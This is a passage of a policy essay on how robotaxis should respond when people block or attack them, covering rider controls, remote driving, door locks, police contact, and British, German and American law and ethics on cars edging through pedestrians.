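The car would have to check that the lane was clear and that the attacker was not holding on to it or lying near a wheel. It should then drive straight at first, because a turning car's rear wheels cut inside the path of its front wheels. A car that turned towards the attacker's side could clear him with its front bumper and still hit him with its rear door. If the middle of the front axle follows a circle of radius R, and the axles are L apart, the middle of the rear axle follows a circle of radius √(R² − L²). With R at 10 metres and L at 3 metres, the rear axle runs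 46 centimetres further in.

The car would start at walking pace so that he could let go, then speed up once he was clear. If he kept up and stepped in front, the car would stop again, and its passenger would be little worse off than before. This rule would not have helped Amina while the men stood in front of her car, but it might have freed Fulop for part of the six minutes.

### Should the rider have a control to drive away?

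Waymo passengers can already tell the car to pull over, or use the app to change its next stop or destination. They can't order it to break traffic rules or, as Koopman told The Washington Post, to drive at someone in self-defence. While a passenger named Elliot was stopped at a red light, a man knocked on the car window and flashed what looked like a knife. Elliot wished someone could have "slammed on the gas", and had no time to call support or the police before the man walked away.

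A control inside the car would be much faster than a call, and it would work without a connection. The passenger can also hear threats and see a weapon that a distant agent might miss. But riders would also press it when they weren't in danger. At the higher estimate above, a million rides would include 40 incidents. If one rider in 1,000 pressed the button out of impatience or curiosity, or by accident, those rides would also produce 1,000 false alarms, and only about 4% of presses would come from someone who needed help. If the button let the car push through people, most of those at risk would be ordinary pedestrians who had at most annoyed a passenger.

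Some riders would misuse it deliberately. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, July 2026) describes two 15-year-olds who had allegedly been drinking and shooting toy guns from a Waymo. In September, the company called the police about two passengers who were handling an assault rifle, according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026). Riders like these shouldn't be able to make the car ignore the people around it, and a robber shouldn't be able to use it as a getaway car.

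The control should therefore trigger only actions that are safe even if a rider presses it without good reason. It could lock the doors against entry from outside, move the rider's call to the front of the support queue and tell the car to leave as soon as it has a clear path. It could also let the rider sound the horn, which Watson wanted to do and couldn't. Honking may not move a determined blocker, but it can attract witnesses. A rider who misused the control could at most wake the neighbours and waste an agent's time, and the operator could disable the horn for riders who abused it.

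### Driving the car from a distance

Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles per hour, which is in principle fast enough to get away from someone on foot. A remote driver also has less reason to overreact than an angry passenger does. Koopman doubted that call-centre workers could respond in time, because working out what is happening may take longer than the passenger can wait. He thought a small team of highly skilled crisis specialists might do better, but said the industry wasn't ready to settle who would be responsible for their decisions.

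The connection also adds delay. Waymo told Markey's office that signals take 150 milliseconds to travel one way between its cars and its American staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff overseas. Tesla gave no figure. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Suppose a child runs in front of a car that someone is driving remotely. The video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the driver, who needs a second to react, and the command to brake takes another 0.15 seconds to return. On a dry road, the car travels this far before it stops:

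| Speed | Before the brakes take hold | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 7.3 m |

The car's own software could brake much sooner than a remote driver, but if it can still brake during remote driving, it will also brake for the attacker. If the remote driver can switch it off, the child's safety depends on a person watching a video feed. Remote driving is therefore most useful when the car is stuck but nobody is in its way, for example when it stays stopped after the attackers have left, as Amina's did.

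If staff can drive a car remotely, a hacker could too. Aurora gives this as a reason why nobody can steer or brake its trucks remotely, according to the letter from Interiano. A company that does allow remote driving should limit it to low speeds, keep automatic braking on for people in the car's path, and record who gave each command. A passenger might still lie about an attack, but the remote driver can check the cameras.

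### Leaving before anyone is close

The safest time to leave is before an attacker reaches the car, because nobody is in its way yet. Leaving early also doesn't require a decision from a remote agent. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes almost 11 seconds to cover 15 metres, which is long enough for a car with free space around it to turn off the road or change lanes.

However, the car can't know in those 11 seconds what the person intends. Amina, Elliot, Moreno and Watson were all at traffic lights when the trouble began, and nearly everyone who walks towards a car at a red light is just crossing the road. The car would have to treat an early departure as an ordinary change of route and obey the signal. In California, for example, it could usually turn right on red after stopping and checking for pedestrians. If the person was harmless, the passenger would lose a minute or two.

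Reversing is a worse choice because it endangers people and traffic behind the car, and once an attacker has hold of the car, reversing is as dangerous as driving forward. The car can prepare by leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead when it stops at a light, as many driving instructors advise, so that it has room to steer out. This has almost no downside and requires no judgement about anyone.

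A rider could misuse an early departure by reporting every passer-by as a threat, but this would only lengthen the ride as long as the car obeys the traffic rules.

### Locked doors and free exit

Elliot's case shows why the doors must stay locked from outside, but locks can also harm passengers who leave the car. Gazetteer SF describes a video in which men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo. According to the bystander who filmed it, the women inside had stepped out and were then locked out while the men were still there.

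Passengers sometimes have to get out quickly, such as when the car is on fire or filling with smoke, or when an attacker breaks a window and reaches inside. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set a Waymo on fire. Waymo's exception for an urgent need to exit makes sense, but Moreno said he and his husband didn't know whether it was safe to get out. An agent can help passengers decide by describing what the cameras show on each side of the car.

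The inside handles should always work, even without power or a connection, and the outside handles should not work for strangers. A passenger who has stepped out should be able to get back in quickly with her phone. She might let someone else in by mistake or under threat, so the agent should be able to see the door while it opens.

Emergency services also need a way in, for example if the passenger has fainted. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door, though he didn't need help. A remote unlock for verified responders would let them check on a sleeping passenger or reach one having a stroke, provided that an attacker couldn't obtain it by posing as a responder.

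### Getting the police there sooner

Waymo tells passengers in immediate danger to call 911, or to press an emergency button in the app to have its support staff contact the police. Both can be slow. When Stephanie called 911 about the men following her, the dispatcher said they couldn't send a police car to a moving vehicle. The dispatcher later asked for the other car's licence plate number, but Stephanie hadn't got it.

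The car already has most of the information police need. It could send them its live position, direction and camera footage, so the passenger wouldn't have to describe them while someone was hitting the window. If another car is following, the self-driving car can also drive somewhere officers can meet it. Waymo has done something similar with passengers it suspected. The car carrying the two 15-year-olds waited in a parking lot until the San Mateo police arrived, according to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026). The company could do the same for a passenger who needs protection, by setting the nearest staffed police station as the destination when she asks for help.

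Faster contact would not have helped Elliot, whose attacker left almost at once, but saving two or three minutes could change the outcome of a ten-minute attack like Watson's. Even so, the system shouldn't call the police automatically whenever it detects shouting or an unresponsive passenger. The 911 calls about sleeping riders show how easily people misread what is happening inside a robotaxi, and software could make the same mistake across thousands of cars. An agent can prevent most false alarms by speaking to the passenger first, but if the passenger has pressed the emergency button and doesn't answer, the agent should call the police.

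Sending police live video from inside the car would expose passengers to scrutiny they hadn't asked for, so the operator should share it only if a passenger asks or in a clear emergency. Video from outside the car raises a similar problem for passers-by, some of whom may be trying to help.

The police also need evidence afterwards. Stephanie, like Watson, asked Waymo for its video and was refused. Waymo told The Washington Post that it responds to lawful requests from investigators. It has reason not to give street footage to anyone who asks, since a rider could use it to find and harass a stranger. Waymo could meet both concerns by saving the footage as soon as a passenger reports an attack and releasing it to the officers on the case, whether or not it wants to press charges over the car.

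### After the attack

Amina suggested that Waymo could have its cars favour routes that avoid the Tenderloin and parts of SoMa, two central San Francisco neighbourhoods where more people run into the street. A passenger may reasonably prefer a longer route late at night, and letting them choose would have little downside. But avoiding these areas permanently would leave everyone who lives there without the service, and the attacks might move elsewhere.

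A better approach would be to make temporary changes after an attack. The operator could move pickups from that corner to a busier, well-lit street nearby and send cars around the block until the attackers had left. A rider could disrupt the service by reporting a fake attack, so an agent should check the recordings before extending the changes. A slow connection would matter little, because the cars could receive the new route before reaching the area.

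After an attack, if the car is still fit to drive, it should prompt the passenger to choose a destination instead of continuing automatically to the original address, because someone may be following her home. If the car's windows are broken, the operator should send another car or a staff member, and an agent should stay on the line until help arrives.

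## What do law and ethics allow the car, and the person blocking it?

If a person blocking the car won't move, the car may have no way around him. In November 2018, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked whether a developer should ever program a car to "edge through" pedestrians, so that anyone who didn't move faced some chance of injury. They asked partly because of the game-theoretic argument that a car that never threatens anyone will make no progress.

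### The edging-through consultation

The commissions counted 125 people and organisations that answered this question. About 60 were strongly against edging through, and about 30 argued for it, mostly in limited circumstances or with safeguards. The commissions described this as a majority against any edging that carried a chance of injury, presumably including people who objected less strongly, since 60 is slightly under half of 125. The split doesn't measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to reply and many were campaign groups, developers or law firms.

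Many opponents found the idea shocking, and one called it a "crazy question". Their best argument was about people who can't get out of the way. A deafblind woman may not notice a car creeping towards her, and a man pushing his own wheelchair may need several seconds to turn it. DeafblindUK would accept edging only if the sensors could stop the car before it touched people like them. Such a car would threaten nobody, so the charity was in effect rejecting what the commissions had described.

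Other opponents argued that people should come before cars. One respondent, Michael Broadbent, wrote that disabled, injured and drunk people should all have more rights than a machine. This is convincing when the car is empty, but if it has a passenger or an ambulance is waiting behind it, the conflict is between people, and the argument doesn't settle whose interests come first.

On the other side, Charles Fox compared the car's threat to nuclear deterrence, in that carrying it out would be extremely rare but had to remain possible. Wayve, a British self-driving company, thought most city centres would probably require edging because of how people already behave there, and that edging would need rigorous testing and public engagement. FiveAI, another developer, pointed out that the risk of hitting people doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to how close a car comes to them. It also thought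 that anyone who refuses to move should expect some possibility of injury, whether or not the car has a human driver.

Fox's argument depends on people having something to fear from the car. Wayve's argument doesn't have to depend on fear, because a car can often pass through a moving crowd at walking pace without frightening anyone. The growth of robotaxi fleets that stop for pedestrians is also evidence against Fox's claim that a completely safe car would make no progress.

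Some respondents took a middle position. The Freight Transport Association, for example, ruled out edging towards people standing still, and Apollo Vehicle Safety opposed deliberate contact. A car that observed both limits could get through a crowd leaving a concert, which is probably most of what Wayve wanted, but it couldn't push a blocker aside.

### What Britain has decided since

None of the 75 recommendations in the 2022 joint report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission deals with self-driving cars edging through pedestrians. The commissions had concluded that nobody could write a digital rule book for every situation in advance. They recommended a forum where regulators, developers and the public could discuss how road rules apply to self-driving cars. Of the 75 people and organisations who responded to this idea, 71 agreed and none disagreed.

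In the report, the commissions thought it wrong to prosecute a company simply because a human driver would face prosecution for the same manoeuvre. They proposed letting a regulator issue warnings and fines, order changes or suspend the car's authorisation. They wanted criminal penalties for companies and senior managers who withheld or misrepresented safety information, with a more serious offence if this led to a death or serious injury. Under that scheme, a developer that programmed a car to push through people would risk losing the car's authorisation, and prosecution if it hid the feature.

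Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Section 2 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and the transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until it takes effect.

Lightwood told Parliament on June 17 that the UK government was consulting on a draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on September 9, according to the law firm CMS (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reported that the government expected the full framework to be ready by late 2027.

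None of the ten principles in the Department for Transport's draft mentions edging or deliberate obstruction, but several are relevant. Under the draft, cars should follow the Highway Code, which advises drivers to be patient and not to get involved when someone behaves badly on the road. Cars should also behave in a way that other people understand, which would be hard to reconcile with randomly refusing to yield, as Sequential Chicken requires. They should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, but a programmed threat would put most of its risk on people who are slow to move.

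The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it. A standard based on behaviour is also better in principle for dealing with people who block cars. A fleet could injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still drive at people who blocked its cars, because these confrontations are too rare to affect the average much. A careful and competent driver may creep through a crowd outside a football ground, but wouldn't drive into someone who had stopped in front of the car.

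### Rules in other countries

A non-binding United Nations resolution on automated vehicles, which the commissions discussed in 2018, recommends that the systems "endeavour to safely tolerate errors" by other road users. Under the resolution, a pedestrian's rule-breaking doesn't excuse a collision. Someone who steps out on purpose hasn't made an error in the usual sense, but he may have misjudged the car's speed, and he still needs it to stop. The department expected the UN regulation approved in June 2026, which uses the same safety standard as the British draft, to come into force in early 2027.

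Germany has more specific rules. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a driverless car to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to human life and not weigh people by their personal characteristics. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and may propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it. A blocked car can nearly always avoid harm by waiting, so these rules give it no reason to drive on.

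In the United States, the states set most traffic law. California's vehicle code requires pedestrians outside a crossing to yield to cars close enough to be an immediate hazard, but drivers still have a duty of care.

A few states have reduced drivers' liability for injuring people in the road. Under a 2021 Iowa law, a driver who takes due care generally doesn't have to pay damages for injuring someone who is blocking traffic during a protest. An Oklahoma law from the same year protects drivers who unintentionally hurt someone while fleeing a riot, if they reasonably believe they are in danger. Neither law seems likely to protect a company that deliberately programmed its cars to keep driving when someone is in the way, because the company would struggle to show that it took due care or that the injury was unintentional.

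### Does a blocker's fault reduce the care he is owed?

In *Davies v Mann*, an English case from 1842, a man left his donkey on a public road with its forefeet tied together, and a wagon ran over it. The court held the wagon's owner liable even if the donkey had no right to be there, because the driver could have avoided hitting it by going at a sensible speed. One judge reasoned that otherwise people could justify driving over a man asleep in the road.

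Modern courts take the victim's fault into account when they set compensation. If the loss is L and the victim's share of the responsibility is f, he receives

(1 − f)L

In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car. The first court held her 90% responsible, an appeal court reduced that to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court settled on 50%, which halved her damages. A man who jumped out as a prank might well have his damages reduced by more. But courts make this reduction only after a collision, and it doesn't give anyone permission to cause one.

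In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that whether people lose their moral protection against harm depends on who is responsible for the threat. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan concludes that the pedestrian may harm the driver to defend herself, because he chose an activity that he knew could endanger others.

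A blocker is far more responsible for the trouble he causes than this driver. If someone has to bear the loss from the obstruction, it is fairer for him to bear it than the passengers or the people stuck behind. That would justify billing him but not breaking his leg, because defensive harm must also be necessary and in proportion to what it prevents, which here is a delay.

Someone who adds up everybody's losses might disagree. Suppose that 20 people each lose five minutes, or 6,000 seconds in total, and that a serious injury is as bad as losing a million seconds. Driving on would then be worthwhile if the chance of seriously injuring the blocker were below 0.6%. Society already trades time against injury when it sets speed limits.

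T. M. Scanlon gives a reason to resist such sums in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a technician at a television station who is trapped under equipment and receiving painful shocks. Engineers can free him at once only by interrupting a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon argues that they should free him however large the audience, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his. By the same reasoning, the car should not endanger the person blocking it, however many people are delayed. Ordinary traffic risk is different because it is spread over nearly everyone who benefits from traffic, whereas a car that drives on places the risk on one person.

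Unlike the technician, the blocker chose to be in the way. That choice weakens his complaint about small burdens such as a fine, but an injury to him would still be far more serious than a five-minute delay for someone else.

### Is a programmed risk worse than an impatient driver's?

The commissions noted that people accept that drivers act in the heat of the moment but worry more about programmers who make similar decisions in advance. An impatient driver who noses into a crowd may not think about the danger at all, while an engineer who programs a car to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of contact has considered the danger and decided how much risk to allow.

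A fleet's scale adds to the difference. In the earlier example, a fleet that threatened blockers just enough to deter a prankster would hit someone about every 18 months if nobody moved. Over ten years, the expected number of collisions would be 6.6, with a 1 − e^(−6.6), or 99.9%, chance of at least one. The engineers could therefore be almost certain that the cars would hit someone, though they couldn't predict whom.

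Any company that runs thousands of cars for long enough can expect them to injure somebody, however careful it is. Mobileye, which develops driving technology, told the commissions that the safest vehicle "never leaves the garage". So the near certainty of injury can't be what makes the programming wrong.

A better explanation is that the programmed threat uses danger as a means of getting the car to its destination. The threat works only if people believe they might get hurt, whereas an injury caused by an ordinary car does nothing to help it get there.

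In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), the philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished two ways of harming someone on purpose: removing a person who is an obstacle, and using a person to gain something, which he thought harder to justify. Pushing a blocker aside with a car is harm of the first kind. Having a fleet occasionally hit someone so that everyone else will give way is also harm of the second kind, because it uses that person as an example to others.

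Fox's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests a possible defence. Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out, if the intention is likely to prevent a great enough harm. A traffic delay isn't a great enough harm, though a nuclear war may be. A leader can also decide at the last moment not to retaliate, whereas the car would do what its software specified.

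The owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa, tired of break-ins, rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened the bedroom door, and it badly injured a trespasser's leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the state's supreme court upheld his award of damages, reasoning that owners may not use a device to inflict serious force that they couldn't lawfully use in person. By the same principle, a company may not program a car to run someone down to save time, because a driver may not do so. The comparison is imperfect because the shotgun was very likely to hurt anyone who opened the door, while such a car would hardly ever hit anyone.

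Planning also lets engineers test a manoeuvre before anyone uses it on a street, and lets outsiders object to it. When the commissions asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, 71 of the 115 respondents who answered said yes. Fox was in favour, and mentioned that a car maker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown some interest in programming its cars to match. A company that sold impatience as a feature would not have an impatient driver's partial excuse that people lose their tempers.

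### When a passenger is under attack

An attack on a passenger changes how much force is proportionate. A man breaking a window to reach someone threatens serious injury, so the objection that the car would be hurting him to save time no longer applies. The reasoning in *Katko v. Briney* also favors letting the car use force here, because if a driver could lawfully use force to escape, the law has less reason to forbid a machine from doing the same.

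But the rules of self-defence are hard to apply to software. English courts ask whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances as the defendant honestly believed them to be. They also accept that people in danger can't weigh their response precisely. A programmer who wrote the car's rule a year earlier had no belief about this attacker and was in no danger. A remote agent watching the attack does have such a belief and can explain it to a court afterwards. The law therefore fits the agent's decision better than an automatic one, although the agent may be too slow.

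Philosophers disagree about how much protection is owed to attackers who aren't responsible for what they do, such as a man in a psychotic episode. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that a victim may kill even an innocent attacker if that is the only way to survive, because the attacker would otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed. McMahan's account gives the man more protection, since he isn't responsible for the threat. This matters for robotaxis because some of the people who attack them are probably ill or intoxicated, and neither a camera nor an agent can reliably tell which ones.

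Under both views, the car may not run over a bystander to get its passenger out of danger. Someone who deliberately blocks the car while a friend smashes the window shares responsibility for the attack, but a passer-by who has stopped in front of the car to film it doesn't.

The operator may still owe its passenger more care than it owes a stranger. California's civil code requires companies that carry paying passengers to use the utmost care for their safety. A court might cite this duty to criticise an operator whose car stayed still when the lane ahead was clear. But the duty wouldn't allow the operator to use force that self-defence doesn't justify.

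### Which offences does a blocker commit?

The commissions concluded that most conceivable forms of interference with self-driving cars were already crimes. Prosecutors in England and Wales could consider several offences.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must show | Does it fit a blocker? |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructing the highway | He wilfully obstructed free passage without lawful authority or excuse | Usually |
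| Causing danger to road users, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 | He intentionally put something on the road or interfered with a vehicle, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person | Only if the obstruction is dangerous |
| Harassment | He harassed someone on at least two occasions | If he repeatedly targets the same person |
| False imprisonment | He unlawfully and deliberately or recklessly prevented someone from leaving | If he traps a passenger |
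| Tampering with a vehicle | He interfered with its brakes or another part of its mechanism | Not if he only stands in front of it |

Under section 22A, an act is "dangerous" if it risks injury or serious damage to property. A man who jumps in front of fast traffic may meet this test, because the car behind could crash into the one that brakes. A man who stands in front of a stationary robotaxi probably doesn't. It is also unclear whether a person's own body counts as something he has put on the road. The more reliably self-driving cars stop, the harder it will be to show that stepping in front of one was obviously dangerous. The obstruction offence doesn't require danger, so it avoids this problem.

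The 2024 Act adds a more serious offence for breaking section 22A if an automated vehicle kills or seriously injures someone as a result. It could apply if a prankster made a robotaxi swerve into a cyclist. The commissions had recommended that the prosecution need prove only that the offender meant to interfere, not that they meant or foresaw the injury. The Scottish Law Commission notes that Scotland's common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct already covers such behaviour.

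The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also extends the tampering offence to self-driving equipment and its software. This change took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Prosecutors could use the extended offence against someone who disables a sensor, but a person can block a car without tampering with it.

Blocking a car falsely imprisons its passengers only if they are completely confined. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), the police stopped a man from walking across a section of Hammersmith Bridge that had been fenced off for spectators at a boat race. The court held that they hadn't imprisoned him, because he was free to go back. A blocker could similarly argue that his victim could have got out of the car, but that argument should fail if getting out meant facing the people who were threatening her, since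 an escape route has to be reasonably safe. California, where Amina's case took place, also has an offence of false imprisonment, which becomes a felony when the offender uses violence or menace.

### Are new offences needed?

Of the 85 respondents who answered the commissions' question about whether interference with self-driving cars required new offences, 53 said yes and 13 said no. Most of their concerns were about hacking, jamming and damaged road signs. Andrew Catlin of the Driving Skills Agency, responding in a personal capacity, proposed an offence for pedestrians similar to careless and inconsiderate driving. He worried that children or adults would amuse themselves by forcing emergency stops, which could hurt passengers or damage goods. FiveAI wanted an offence of bullying or "gaming" the cars, though it accepted that new laws could also publicise the idea.

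Some of the objections were that new offences would duplicate existing law. London's Metropolitan Police thought them unnecessary, and the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, complained that the statute book was already overcrowded. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation called the fear of pedestrians stepping out "somewhat exaggerated". The commissions decided that the law was "good enough for now", and that legislating before specific problems appeared could make it less clear.

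Great Britain has no general jaywalking offence, and pedestrians may cross most roads wherever they like. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, suggested moving closer to American jaywalking laws. A group of rights-of-way managers objected that most country roads have no pavement, so walkers have to walk in the road, and that a ban could cut footpaths off from one another. A jaywalking law would also apply mainly to people who want to cross, and an obstruction law already covers those who want to stop the car.

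Some American states and cities have instead relaxed their jaywalking laws. Since 2023, California police have been able to stop someone for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024, after figures showed that more than 90% of the previous year's tickets had gone to Black and Latino people. That disparity is a strong reason not to bring such laws back for robotaxis. California's reform also has the same effect as the danger test in section 22A. A car that is sure to stop makes a collision less likely, which gives the police less reason to intervene.

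California has a separate offence of wilfully and maliciously obstructing a person's free movement on a street. A passenger in the robotaxi or a driver stuck behind it clearly counts as a person, but if the car is empty and holds up nobody else, there may be no victim.

### Obstruction as protest

Protesters may have a defence that pranksters lack. In 2017, four people lay down in a road leading to a London arms fair and blocked it for about 90 minutes. In *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), the UK Supreme Court restored their acquittals. It held that even a deliberate obstruction can have a lawful excuse if convicting the protesters would disproportionately restrict their rights to free expression and assembly. Courts consider how long the protesters block the road, how important the road is, whether there is another route and whether the protesters remain peaceful.

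A protester who held up an empty robotaxi for ten minutes on a quiet street would have a reasonable case. His case would be much weaker if he trapped a frightened passenger or delayed an ambulance. Parliament has since tightened the law on disruption. A 2022 law made obstructing the highway punishable by prison, and the Public Order Act 2023 created an offence of interfering with important infrastructure, including major roads.

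The US Constitution also protects protest but allows governments to keep streets open. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court said, for example, that nobody could insist on holding a street meeting in Times Square at rush hour.

In 1995, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that protesters who merely sat in front of a vehicle did not use force against its driver, because only his reluctance to hit them stopped him. Later that year, the Federal Court of Justice held that such protesters did use force against the drivers behind, because the first vehicle was a physical barrier. This reasoning fits empty robotaxis well, since a person who blocks one coerces nobody inside but uses the car to trap the people behind it.

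### Footage as evidence

A robotaxi records footage from several angles of anyone who obstructs it. Two respondents, including the law firm Kennedys, told the commissions that this footage could help to prosecute blockers. It can show how often the person stepped out, how close the car was and whether anyone was behind it. If it shows that the person kept returning, that is also some evidence that they meant to obstruct the car.

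The car's video is better evidence of what a person did than of why he did it. It may not show the friend lying on the pavement or the threat that made him run into the road. The company also chooses what to release, and a ten-second clip of him blocking the car could leave out that it had just failed to yield to him at a crossing. A defendant should therefore get the footage from before and after the incident, along with the car's speed and braking data. Neither side should have to rely on the software's label for what he was doing.

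The evidence also has to be kept until someone needs it. The commissions recommended that companies keep basic data for 39 months so that insurers could settle claims. The data would show where the car was and whether it was driving itself, but would be of limited use without video. Keeping every pedestrian's image for that long would seriously intrude on their privacy, which is another reason to save video only after someone reports an incident.

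### Does enforcement deter?

Prosecutors find it easier to deal with people who damage cars than with people who only delay them. In July 2024, San Francisco's district attorney charged a man with vandalism over slashed tyres on 17 Waymos. The man who trapped Waymos in Denver faced no charges, and prosecutors there saw no damage. Treating the attack on the Waymo carrying Sherman Watson as an assault on him, rather than as damage to the company's property, would have put the passenger's interests first.

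A fine deters a blocker only if he is likely enough to be caught. If a prank is worth £20 to him and the fine is £500, the police would have to catch him more than once in every 25 attempts to deter him. If they catch him once in every 1,000, the expected fine is 50p per attempt, and raising the fine to £5,000 raises the expected fine to only £5. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in general and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

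Repeat offenders are more likely to be caught. If the chance of being caught is 1% for each obstruction, the chance of being caught at least once is about 10% after ten obstructions and 78% after 150. The real chance probably rises faster, because the police can compare footage and wait where the offender usually appears.

Enforcement is therefore most promising against people who repeatedly block cars or who attack passengers, because the police have more evidence and a stronger reason to investigate. It is unlikely to deter a teenager who stops one car for 20 seconds or a drunk man who isn't thinking about the consequences, and a protester who wants publicity may even welcome a trial.
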